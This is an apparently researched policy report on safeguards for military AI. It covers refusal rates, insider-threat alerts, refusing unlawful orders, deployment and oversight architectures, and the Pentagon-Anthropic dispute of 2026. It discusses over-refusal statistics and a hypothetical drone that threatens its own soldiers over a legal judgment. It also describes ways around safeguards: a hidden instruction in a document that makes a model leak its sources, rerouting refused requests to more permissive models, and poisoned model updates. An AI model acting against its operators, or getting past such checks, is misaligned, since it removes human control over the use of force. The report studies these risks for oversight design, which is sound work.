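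Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. It could also mean that a model refuses only forbidden requests. If one request in 1,000 on a military network is forbidden, a model that refuses only those has a refusal rate of 0.1%, while a model that refuses nothing has a rate of 0%. Both rates are minimal, so a low refusal rate doesn't show whether a model would refuse a spy's forbidden request.

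A contract could remove the ambiguity by setting a maximum refusal rate for an agreed set of legitimate requests, much like the EdgeRunner questions, and a minimum refusal rate for an agreed set of forbidden ones. A supplier that switched off every safeguard to meet the first target would then miss the second.

### Replacing civilian guardrails instead of removing them

Mieke Eoyang's article in Defense One describes several dangers that the forbidden set would have to cover, some of them from outside. Hackers could log in with stolen credentials, or they could attack the companies that train and tailor the models so that they could change what the models tell everyone else.

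Other dangers come from legitimate users. A disgruntled service member might ask for a plan to get around security and sell classified data or leaders' emails. Someone might use a military network to prepare a ransomware attack, in which hackers lock a victim's files and demand payment. Eoyang notes that Anthropic has caught people manipulating Claude into helping with such attacks.

The hardest case involves no crime and nothing on the network that would look like an intrusion. Eoyang imagines a service member who stands watch over nuclear weapons and has come to believe, through long conversations with chatbots at home and at work, that the world is a computer simulation.

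A filter that looks for violent language would miss most of this. A request to compress a folder and send it in small pieces contains no such language, and neither does a conversation about whether reality is an illusion. The designer needs new guardrails for these cases and should keep the civilian ones that still apply, such as the training that makes a chatbot respond carefully to a person in distress. FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner partly agree. They call for military models with no refusals at all, but they write in their closing statement that many safety behaviours should stay and that developers should drop only those that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission.

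Eoyang asks the Pentagon and AI companies to decide which requests a system should block, redirect, or immediately report to the user's command. The article doesn't sort the requests itself, but the differences between the three responses suggest which requests each one suits.

Blocking suits requests for information that is dangerous in itself and that hardly anyone needs, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. However, the person may still try another tool, and the block can tip off a thief that the system has flagged something.

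Redirecting suits people who have a real need but have asked for the wrong thing or in the wrong place. Eoyang's example is OpenAI's "safe completions", in which the model gives as much help as it safely can instead of flatly refusing. The model might give the maintenance unit's number to a soldier who asks how to disable a vehicle's speed limiter, and might tell one who writes about feeling hopeless how to reach a doctor or chaplain.

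Alerting command makes sense when the danger continues after the conversation ends. If someone is stealing files with a borrowed password, a refusal leaves the thief inside the network, and only a person can lock the account and find out what was taken. But an alert can harm an innocent user more than a refusal would.

### False alarms and the privacy of troops

Real insider threats are rare, so even an accurate detector would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 170 of the 1.7 million users on a platform about the size of GenAI.mil pose a real threat in a given month. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else would raise 153 correct alerts and about 17,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. At 15 minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 27 people working full time. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could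 wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 11,000.

The figures are invented, but any detector of rare events has the same problem. Its designer can reduce false alarms by looking for patterns instead of single questions, as Eoyang recommends. A question about how the network detects large downloads may be idle curiosity, but it is more worrying after a week of searches through files outside the user's job. To detect such patterns, the system must keep and compare weeks of each person's conversations. This would reduce the number of innocent people investigated but put everyone under closer surveillance.

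Troops have less privacy at work than most civilians, and the military can reasonably record what they do on its networks. But conversations with a chatbot may be more revealing than emails, because people ask it about debts, marriages and fears that they would not mention to a colleague. Soldiers who expect an officer to see these questions will probably stop asking them or ask a chatbot on a personal phone. The military would then miss the signs of trouble that the questions could have revealed, and might also lose control of some sensitive information.

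Pentagon rules for mental-health care offer a precedent. By default, clinicians do not tell a commander when a service member seeks help. The exceptions include a serious risk of harm to the patient, to others or to the mission, and people in sensitive posts such as nuclear weapons duty. A chatbot is a worse judge of these risks than a clinician, so it shouldn't report more readily than one. Under similar rules, a chatbot could report Eoyang's nuclear watchkeeper but not a supply clerk who writes about a divorce.

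The same caution applies to who receives the alert. A trained reviewer outside the user's unit could read the flagged exchange without the user's name, and ask for the name only if the text justified it. This would slow the response, so a suspected theft in progress might need a faster route, such as suspending the account while the reviewer reads. Suspending the account of someone running an operation is also risky, which is a reason to let a duty officer restore access quickly.

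### Whether a model should refuse an unlawful order

Soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, which is one that any reasonable person would recognise as illegal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard ask whether a machine should also refuse orders that look manifestly unlawful, orders that break the law of armed conflict or the rules of engagement in other ways, and even orders that look immoral. The case for refusal is strongest for manifestly unlawful orders, because recognising them takes the least judgment.

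The legal scholars O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that AI agents with government power should refuse to break a core set of laws. They use an example from a Supreme Court dissent by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who imagined a president ordering a Navy SEAL team to kill a political rival. Even if the president were immune from prosecution, the SEALs would have a duty to refuse and could face punishment if they obeyed. AI agents trained only for loyalty, which O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan call "AI henchmen", would have no such duty and no punishment to fear.

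Their main concern is domestic uses of power, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment, but the argument also applies to war. A commander who wants to shell a village needs people to choose the aim points, move the ammunition and fire the guns, and any of them can refuse. Giving one of these jobs to software removes a person who might have refused. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan point out that suing the government afterwards is a weak substitute because officials often have legal immunity.

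Models can already recognise openly illegal requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test in which researchers at the Luxembourg Tech School gave eight models 322 prompts designed to obtain help with violating the law of armed conflict, such as advice on attacking civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and three, including GPT-4o, refused over 98%. A military should want to keep these refusals, and a contract that required only that models refuse less often would put them at risk.

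Recognising a plainly illegal request is easier than noticing an illegal act in the middle of a plan. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 crisis simulations in which GPT-4o and two other models made military decisions. All three chose civilian targets, at rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. GPT-4o handled explicit requests for war crimes very well but did badly when it had to choose lawful targets itself. Li and colleagues found a likely reason: when the newer models they tested broke the law, it was mostly because they failed to notice that a legal limit applied.

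A dishonest commander can deceive the model, because it knows about the target only what its users and databases supply. Someone who wants to destroy a village can describe it as an ammunition depot, so refusals would stop careless or candid wrongdoers more often than cunning ones. An enemy can also prevent a lawful attack by planting a false report that a real depot is a school.

The law can be uncertain even when the facts are clear. Wilkins reports in *Hegseth’s New Pentagon AI* that soon after the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its chatbot described a reported order to kill two survivors of a US strike on a boat as "an unambiguously illegal order". The White House defended the strike as lawful. An article in Lawfare also says such an order would be illegal, but questions whether US law makes clear in general which orders are illegal. It suggests six ways Congress could clarify the law,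 including by specifying what to do when an order's legality is uncertain. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether a legal requirement for AI to refuse would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

Some critics object more to who decides what a model refuses than to the refusals themselves. The Wire's *Why Pentagon's Blacklisting of Claude Exposes a Vacuum in International Humanitarian Law* says that a company that trains its model to refuse autonomous targeting is judging what force is permissible, which states used to decide by negotiating treaties. Khlaaf worries about corporations making these decisions as well as about models without safeguards. The objection is fair when the refusals enforce a company's own ethics (suppliers' red lines raise the same problem), but weaker when they enforce a law that already binds the user. O'Keefe and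 Ramakrishnan propose that Congress fund government AI agents only if the agents pass a test of whether they obey the law. Legislators would then choose the rules, and companies would only train the models to follow them.

The consequences of a refusal depend on what the machine controls. If a planning model refuses to write a strike order, an officer can write it by hand, so a mistaken refusal mostly causes delay. A drone that refuses to fire may leave its own side undefended. Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, imagine a machine that goes beyond refusing and intervenes. In 1968, American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 people in the Vietnamese village of My Lai. Hugh Thompson, a US helicopter pilot, landed to protect villagers and told his crew to shoot the soldiers if they fired on the villagers or on him.

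Probasco and Jang ask what a drone in Thompson's place should do. It could send the soldiers pictures showing that the people below were unarmed, report to a higher headquarters a commander who ignored the warning or, at the extreme, threaten to fire. Each step makes the drone harder to ignore and leaves the soldiers less freedom to use their own judgment. Probasco and Jang don't recommend giving machines more authority, and Drinkall's results are a strong reason not to let one fire on its own side over a legal judgment.

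The evidence supports having a planning model refuse in a narrow set of cases, when the request itself describes a manifestly unlawful act, such as killing prisoners or attacking people the user calls civilians. Models are good at recognising these requests, and legitimate users almost never need to make them, except in work such as legal training, which could have its own permissions. When the law or the facts are in doubt, the model should identify the problem and send the plan to a military lawyer rather than refuse, because tests have not shown that models have the legal skill to decide such cases.

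Designers also have to consider the soldier who wants to disobey. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of the requests, often after discussing what was wrong with the rule. The study covered rules in general, not military orders, but a model with this habit might also refuse to help a soldier who asks how to avoid carrying out an order to shoot prisoners. If the system also sends alerts to the chain of command, it could report the soldier to the officer who gave the order.

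## Where the model runs and who maintains its safeguards

The filters, refusals and alerts described so far need maintenance. When a user finds wording that gets around them, someone must notice, write a fix and install it. Who can do this depends on where the model runs and who operates it.

### Three ways to deploy a model

In a supplier-run cloud service, the supplier operates the model in a data centre, as OpenAI does with the consumer version of ChatGPT. Military users send requests and receive answers over a network. The supplier can monitor the traffic and tighten a filter overnight. If the link to the data centre fails, users lose access to the model.

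A supplier can also hand over a copy of its model for the government or a contractor to run on a closed network. The Pentagon got Claude this way, with Palantir hosting it inside secure military networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* In April 2026, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon had deployed Claude, the company could not see how the military used it and had no "kill switch" (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). By that account, Anthropic could shape Claude through training before delivery, but someone inside the network had to install any later correction.

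Edge deployment puts the model on a device in the field, such as a drone or a vehicle's computer. The model keeps working when an enemy jams the radio, but nobody elsewhere can monitor, fix or stop it until the link returns. An enemy who captures the device can also study the model to find inputs that fool it. The Pentagon has considered this kind of use for commercial models. In 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to prototype systems for the Pentagon, and TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* lists the Edge Data Mesh, a data network for units in the field, among the platforms for those systems.

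| | Supplier-run cloud | Closed government network | Edge device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the traffic? | The supplier, and the military through its own logs | The military and any contractor that hosts the model | The unit with the device; others only when it uploads its logs |
| Who can update a classifier? | The supplier | The host, often with a fix from the supplier | The military, when the device reconnects or returns |
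| Who can change the model? | The supplier | The host, by installing another version | The military, when the device reconnects or returns |
| Who can switch it off? | The supplier or the military | The military or the host | The unit with the device; a distant commander only while the link works |
| What happens if communications fail? | Users lose the model | Users on the same site keep it, distant users lose it, and fixes stop arriving | The model keeps working without outside supervision |

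These arrangements are typical, but a contract can change any of them. Knowing that a model runs in the cloud also tells you little about who controls it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Palantir brought Claude to US defence users on Amazon's cloud. Yet Anthropic said it saw none of the traffic.

### OpenAI's architecture

The arrangement OpenAI described on 28 February 2026 and updated on 2 March gives the company much more control than Anthropic said it had. Every request goes to a model in a data centre. OpenAI runs the safety stack around the model and has "full discretion" over what the stack contains. Its classifiers are meant to verify that nobody uses the model for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, and OpenAI can update them as it learns of new evasions.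 Engineers with security clearances help military staff use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

According to OpenAI, other AI companies have weakened their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. A classifier may detect a violation, which a written policy cannot do. This is an advantage of OpenAI's design, but someone still has to act on the result. In its statement, OpenAI does not explain whether the classifiers block a suspicious request or only flag it, who may read a flagged message that contains secrets, or how many researchers do this work. It says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. The contract signed on 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out the whole section before releasing the document to The Intercept.

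The presidential memorandum of June 2026 may also limit OpenAI's discretion. It requires the government's approval for preventing use of the system or materially modifying it, and a classifier update that started blocking some targeting requests would arguably do both. If the memorandum covers such updates, OpenAI can tighten its safeguards on the government's use only with the government's agreement.

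### Can a model in a data centre direct a weapon?

OpenAI argues that its cloud service could not power fully autonomous weapons because they "would require edge deployment". This is true of some weapons. A drone that must keep searching for targets after the enemy jams its radio can't depend on a distant server. A large model may also take several seconds to respond, which is too slow to steer a drone in its final approach.

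A weapon with a working data link can take instructions from anywhere. American crews have long flown armed drones by satellite from bases thousands of miles away, and software could take the crew's place. The drone would send an image to a data centre, where a language model would pick out a vehicle and return its coordinates. Another program would pass the coordinates to the drone, which would attack. No person would have chosen the target, even though the language model ran only in the data centre. Jamming the link would stop the weapon from finding new targets, but until then it would be autonomous.

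The model might also be used before launch, to list target coordinates for missiles that need no link in flight. It is a decision-support system if people check each target, but it has in effect chosen the targets if they load the list unread. A cloud model could also write the targeting software that a drone later runs on its own computer.

Claude's use in the Iran war shows how closely a remote model can be involved in a strike. In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that US Central Command had used it for "target identification", according to The Intercept. The same month Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, and that it had no connection to "effectors", the systems that produce a physical effect such as a weapon launch. Claude could therefore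 help find a target but could not fire at it. This limit came from the missing connection rather than the model's location, since engineers can connect a model in a data centre to a weapon as well as one on a drone.

OpenAI's classifiers may not detect that its model is connected to a weapon, because a request for coordinates can look the same whether an officer or a launcher will receive the answer. To verify that its limit on autonomous weapons is being followed, OpenAI would need to know which programs receive the model's output. The military would also need to stop those programs from passing the output to a weapon without a person's approval.

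The cloud-only promise also covers only the models OpenAI supplies under this agreement. For example, the open-weight OpenAI model that EdgeRunner adapted for military work runs without OpenAI's classifiers. Cloud delivery is only one of OpenAI's protections, but it technically rules out autonomous weapons only if those weapons have to work without a connection to the cloud.

### When the supplier is the risk

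A supplier that can update a classifier to stop misuse can also disrupt a lawful operation. Suppose it changes a filter to block a new trick for getting bomb-making instructions. The next morning, an engineer unit finds that the model no longer answers questions about demolishing bridges. The supplier has unintentionally taken away a tool that the unit's plans relied on.

Wei and Shu describe five ways a supplier can shape military decisions without any authority to command. Ordinary business practice is enough to cause all five. The supplier can build its own restrictions into the model or change the model's behaviour in an update. It can threaten to withdraw the service or raise the price. It can hold the only records that explain why the model refused something. Finally, the military may gradually adapt its procedures to whatever the supplier's product allows.

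The Pentagon raised similar concerns about Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court upheld the company's designation as a supply chain risk in September 2026, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the idea of a real-time kill switch and asked about a remaining concern that the model is unpredictable. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, suggested that the main problem was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports both remarks and notes that other companies' models are also opaque.

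If Anthropic had no access to Claude after delivery, it could not have switched the model off during a battle. It could still have declined to supply the next version, or supplied one with new limits. That matters because, as one participant in the hearing said, AI will be "totally different" in three months. But fear of a supplier's technical control can't fully explain the Pentagon's choice, because the Pentagon replaced a company that said it had no such control with one that says it runs and updates the safeguards itself. Disagreement over the permitted uses and distrust of Anthropic probably explain more.

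### Replacing one model with another

One protection is a contract that names an exact version of the model, which the supplier may not alter (pinning), and gives the military the right to return to an earlier version if a new one causes trouble (rollback). Both measures are safer if the military holds its own copy of the model, but without the necessary legal rights it might not be allowed to fix that copy. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) discusses Pentagon guidance from August 2025 on securing the intellectual property rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems throughout their lives.

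Another protection is to have a second model ready. Emil Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier can fall behind its competitors.

The removal of Claude showed how long replacing a model can take. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the model itself was simple. The rest of the work was slow because each connection to other software had to be removed separately, and the replacement had to pass security reviews in a department where, Kahn said, even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Before the ban, ASIS International expected removal to take at least three months, citing Defense One (2026) on the work involved, including reconfiguring the data that staff feed into the models and checking that the replacements performed as expected. By Michael's estimate,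 about 10% of the overall transition remained on 10 September, more than six months after the ban in late February, although Maven had switched months earlier.

Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. These are the impressions of a senior official who defended the decision, and speed and popularity don't show that the targets are right. Kahn worries that automation bias may increase right after a switch to a new model. People who have used a model for months learn where it tends to go wrong, so they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones, and the heaviest users have the most to relearn.

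Interchangeable models also weaken the suppliers' safeguards. If one model refuses a request, a user or an automatic program can send it to another, so the most permissive model determines what every user can do. Many refusals are mistakes, as EdgeRunner's test showed, so trying another model is often useful. But when the request involves force, the system should record the first refusal and show it to a person. Otherwise, correct refusals can be bypassed unnoticed along with mistaken ones.

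### A government-owned layer

Wei and Shu propose that the state own the software between the models and any action. If a model recommends striking a warehouse, for example, it returns the recommendation in a standard format and cannot issue a command. Government software has already labelled the underlying data with its source and reliability. It then checks the recommendation against the mission's rules and sends it to someone authorized to approve or reject it. The software also logs the model's version, the request, the rules triggered and the person's decision.

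Because every model uses the same format, the software can send the next request to a different supplier's model without anyone rebuilding the approval process. If no model is available, staff use a slower method planned in advance. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers test whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. Allies could also work together without buying the same model, as long as their systems recorded sources and approvals in compatible ways.

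Wei and Shu did not test their proposed design, and they keep secret how their own version, the "Energetic Paradigm", works internally. A standard format might also remove the doubts that a model expressed in its full answer, and an attacker who broke into the layer could interfere with every model at once.

Ownership is a harder problem. In Maven, Palantir already supplies much of the software between the models and the users. Replacing Claude with three competitors made the Pentagon less dependent on any one model company but did not reduce its dependence on Palantir. To really own such a layer, the government would need its own engineers who could maintain it.

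If the government maintained the safeguards itself, it would control which requests the system refuses. The limits would stay stable when the models change, and elected officials have a better claim than a company to set them. But the institution giving the orders could then loosen the limits on its own orders, and no supplier's classifier would be left to catch a forbidden one. Requiring approval from outside the operational command for any rule change, and logging each change in a record the command cannot delete, would partly address this risk.

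### Freezing a tested version or patching it

A frozen model behaves the way it did when the military tested it, and users can learn its faults. It also keeps any weakness that an enemy discovers. If a hidden instruction in a captured document can make one unit's model leak its sources, the same trick may work on every unit with that version. A patch fixes the weakness but may introduce a new fault, so the military has to spend time retesting the system.

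The trade-off comes down to a simple comparison. Let *d* be the expected damage for each day the weakness stays open, *T* the number of days a full retest takes, *q* the probability that the untested patch causes a serious new fault, and *B* the damage from that fault. If a full retest would catch every such fault, installing the patch immediately is better than waiting when

*d* × *T* > *q* × *B*.

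In a hypothetical case, the weakness causes 2 units of damage a day, a full retest takes 30 days, and the patch has a 10% chance of introducing a fault that causes 400 units of damage. Waiting for the full retest results in 60 units of damage, while patching at once results in an expected 40. A two-day test that catches 80% of new faults lowers the expected total to 12, with 4 from the delay and 8 from the faults it misses. If the weakness causes only 0.1 units of damage a day, waiting for the full retest is the best choice because it results in just 3 units.

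The hardest number to estimate is *d*, because it depends on whether the enemy has found the weakness. Because *d* can rise suddenly, a fixed update schedule won't suit every patch. The military could instead keep a short test ready for emergencies and use the full test for routine upgrades.

ChatGPT's arrival on GenAI.mil shows how slow approval can be. In June, OpenAI expected the launch in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). The Pentagon approved ChatGPT on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). A small patch should need less work than a new product, but a review of that length would be far too slow for a weakness that an enemy was already exploiting. It is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's aim of deploying new models within 30 days of their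 release.

Designers can ease the conflict by freezing some parts of the system and leaving others open to change. A new classifier can block a known attack while the model behind it stays the same, and staff can remove the classifier quickly if it starts blocking legitimate work. Staff can also give a patch to a few units first and keep the old version running elsewhere, so that a bad update doesn't disable the whole force. Even with the model frozen, the system's answers can change if the database it searches or its standing instructions change, so the log has to record the versions of all of them, including the model.

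A drone in the field runs whatever version of the model it had at launch, and a fleet may carry several versions at once because some drones were away when a patch arrived. Commanders need to know which drones still have the weakness that the patch fixes, and may have to ground them.

### Company engineers inside military projects

Under the contract of 27 February, OpenAI's engineers help government staff set up and use the system. They can work in "warfighting support settings" that include combatant commands, the headquarters responsible for operations in a region or function. The Intercept found no "System Oversight" section in the documents it received about xAI's or Google's agreements, but the companies' contracts for classified networks, which it was still waiting for, may contain one.

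The 2025 contracts had already created close ties between the Pentagon and the four companies. All four agreed to send engineers and policy experts to simulation exercises, and Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI. In return, the companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats, along with datasets for measuring how well models perform military tasks. Suppliers need some of this information to build useful safeguards. But a company that has seen the test data can train its model to do well on it, so the Pentagon should keep some tests secret from all suppliers.

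Engineers on site may notice things a classifier misses. For example, an engineer who helps connect the model to a planning system will know whether its output goes to an officer's screen or straight to a weapon. This knowledge could close the gap in OpenAI's cloud-only argument if the engineer is free to object and someone with power over the project listens.

The engineer's position makes this difficult. Their main job is to help the command use the product, and their employer wants the contract to succeed. They also need a security clearance, which the government can revoke, and they can't take classified concerns to the press. OpenAI says its architecture lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its limits. That verification may be independent of the Pentagon, but OpenAI's commercial interests could still influence it.

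Heidy Khlaaf makes the same objection to the risk forecasts that the companies agreed to provide. Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and stressed speculative dangers that suit them. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* describes a wider pattern in which industry leaders are gaining influence over how the military buys, tests and oversees technology they have a financial stake in.

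Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the companies' supposed limits because they had agreed to refine models for uses including "autonomous systems". That phrase can also cover supply vehicles and unarmed drones, so it does not prove that any company broke a promise about weapons. The redactions keep outsiders from learning what the work involved.

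OpenAI could reduce the conflict by having the safety researchers who look for misuse report to someone other than the managers of its Pentagon account. The researchers would still be OpenAI employees, so an independent check would need a government inspector from outside the command, with the same access to the system as the company's engineers and enough technical skill to challenge what they say.

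## Who decides the permitted uses: law, contracts and suppliers' limits

An inspector or a classifier can only check a use against an existing rule. For most of 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who should write those rules. They disagreed about only two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that work without human control. The dispute ended Claude's role in the US military, led to two federal court rulings with opposite results, and influenced the wording of OpenAI's contract.

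### Three answers

The Pentagon holds that elected government and the law set the limits on military AI. In the AI strategy issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language lets the military use a model for anything the law permits. Because the law already binds the military, the language's only effect is to remove the supplier's restrictions.

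The main argument for the standard is accountability. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress who misuses the armed forces, but not the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026) makes a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. A supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" leaves military planners uncertain about what their tools will do. Having several suppliers with different restrictions would make this worse, because planners would have to know which model runs inside each program and what its maker forbids.

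Exceptions to a supplier's limits also cause trouble if the military has to call the supplier to get them, because nobody could make that call during a missile attack. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a declaration in which Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him, at a meeting in December 2025, that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

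The word "lawful" is the weak point of the Pentagon's answer. The executive branch's lawyers usually decide first what the law permits, often in secret. Outside lawyers may disagree, as they did over the reported order to kill survivors of a boat strike.

Anthropic holds that a supplier may rule out a few uses whatever the circumstances. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he ruled out two uses, for different reasons.

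Amodei conceded that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical for defence, but argued that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and the Pentagon had not accepted. Amodei's argument resembles a crane maker's refusal to approve its crane for a load it can't bear. Tests could settle whether the models are reliable enough, so the argument doesn't give the supplier a permanent say. But it leaves the supplier judging its own product, and a commander might reasonably accept an unreliable weapon when the alternative is to have none.

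On mass surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale. Anthropic's technical knowledge helps explain why AI makes bought data more dangerous, but an AI company has no special authority on the political question of whether the country should allow the practice. The company can reply that it only decides what it sells. Even Thayer agrees that a company may "decline its business" with the government, but objects to a company selling to the military while keeping control over lawful uses.

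The third answer is that legislation should set the limits. Both sides' arguments partly support this. If the problem with bought data is that the law has not caught up, the natural remedy is a new law, and the elected government that the Pentagon invokes includes Congress. Unlike a contract, a statute would apply to every supplier's model, including open-weight ones, and would still apply after the military replaced one company with another. The funding rule that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose would work this way, and so would a guaranteed minimum time for human decisions. However, Congress can take years to pass a law, or may never pass it.

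To compare the three answers, suppose a military command buys location records for every phone in an American city and wants a model to list the people who attended a protest and name their friends and employers. The Pentagon's standard allows this if the command's lawyers find legal authority for it. Anthropic's terms forbid it even if it is legal. Under the third answer, permission depends on whether Congress has passed a law on bought data, and until it does, the Pentagon's standard applies.

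### From the January strategy to the blacklisting

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its civilian one and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then cleared it for top secret work.

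The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to March. Amodei wrote in one email that the limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations.

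The Pentagon's distrust grew after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January and an Anthropic executive later asked a contractor about Claude's part in the operation. Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Before the blacklisting, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

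On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might make it supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential. A government could consistently believe that a product is essential and its supplier unreliable, but it would be odd to force a company it suspects of sabotage to keep supplying the armed forces.

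Anthropic refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI signed its own agreement the same day.

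The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page risk memo that Michael wrote on 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. The same day, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, which was much narrower than what Hegseth had announced.

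### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it a risk under two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a risky supplier from national security systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly, and challenges under it go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Officials had rarely used either law. Lawfare found one publicly reported use before Anthropic's case and argued that the designation went beyond what Congress had authorised.

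The courts differed from the start. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures before her while the case continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

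| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August, Judge Lin | 25 September, two judges to one |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| What counts as a supply chain risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by any person, whatever the motive |
| Notice to Anthropic | The government owed the company a hearing first | A hearing afterwards was enough |
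| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | The Pentagon acted on a refused contract term |
| Result | Set aside the designation and the wider bans | Upheld the designation |

Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert acts, such as hidden malicious code, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The Pentagon had also changed its account of the danger, first warning that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, then dropping that claim and arguing that the company might poison a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. Lin also found no sign that Hegseth had weighed milder measures, as the law requires. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, when it should have come from the Pentagon's intelligence chief. Lin did reject Anthropic's claim that the president had no authority at all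 to issue the order to agencies. The ruling left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another company.

The D.C. Circuit's majority used a broader definition. Under the 2018 law, a risk exists if any person may "manipulate" a product in a way that denies its function. Anthropic pointed out that it had no back door into Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". In the majority's view, Anthropic's good intentions made no difference because the definition depends only on what the company does.

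At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, had offered a simpler remedy. Axios reports Dunbar saying that the government could stop doing business with the company if it didn't trust the model. That would have ended the Pentagon's own purchases but might have left Claude in contractors' products. The majority held that Hegseth could make a clean break and did not have to examine every contractor's use of the model.

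Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Henderson argued that "manipulate" implies deception because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". On this reading, the word does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

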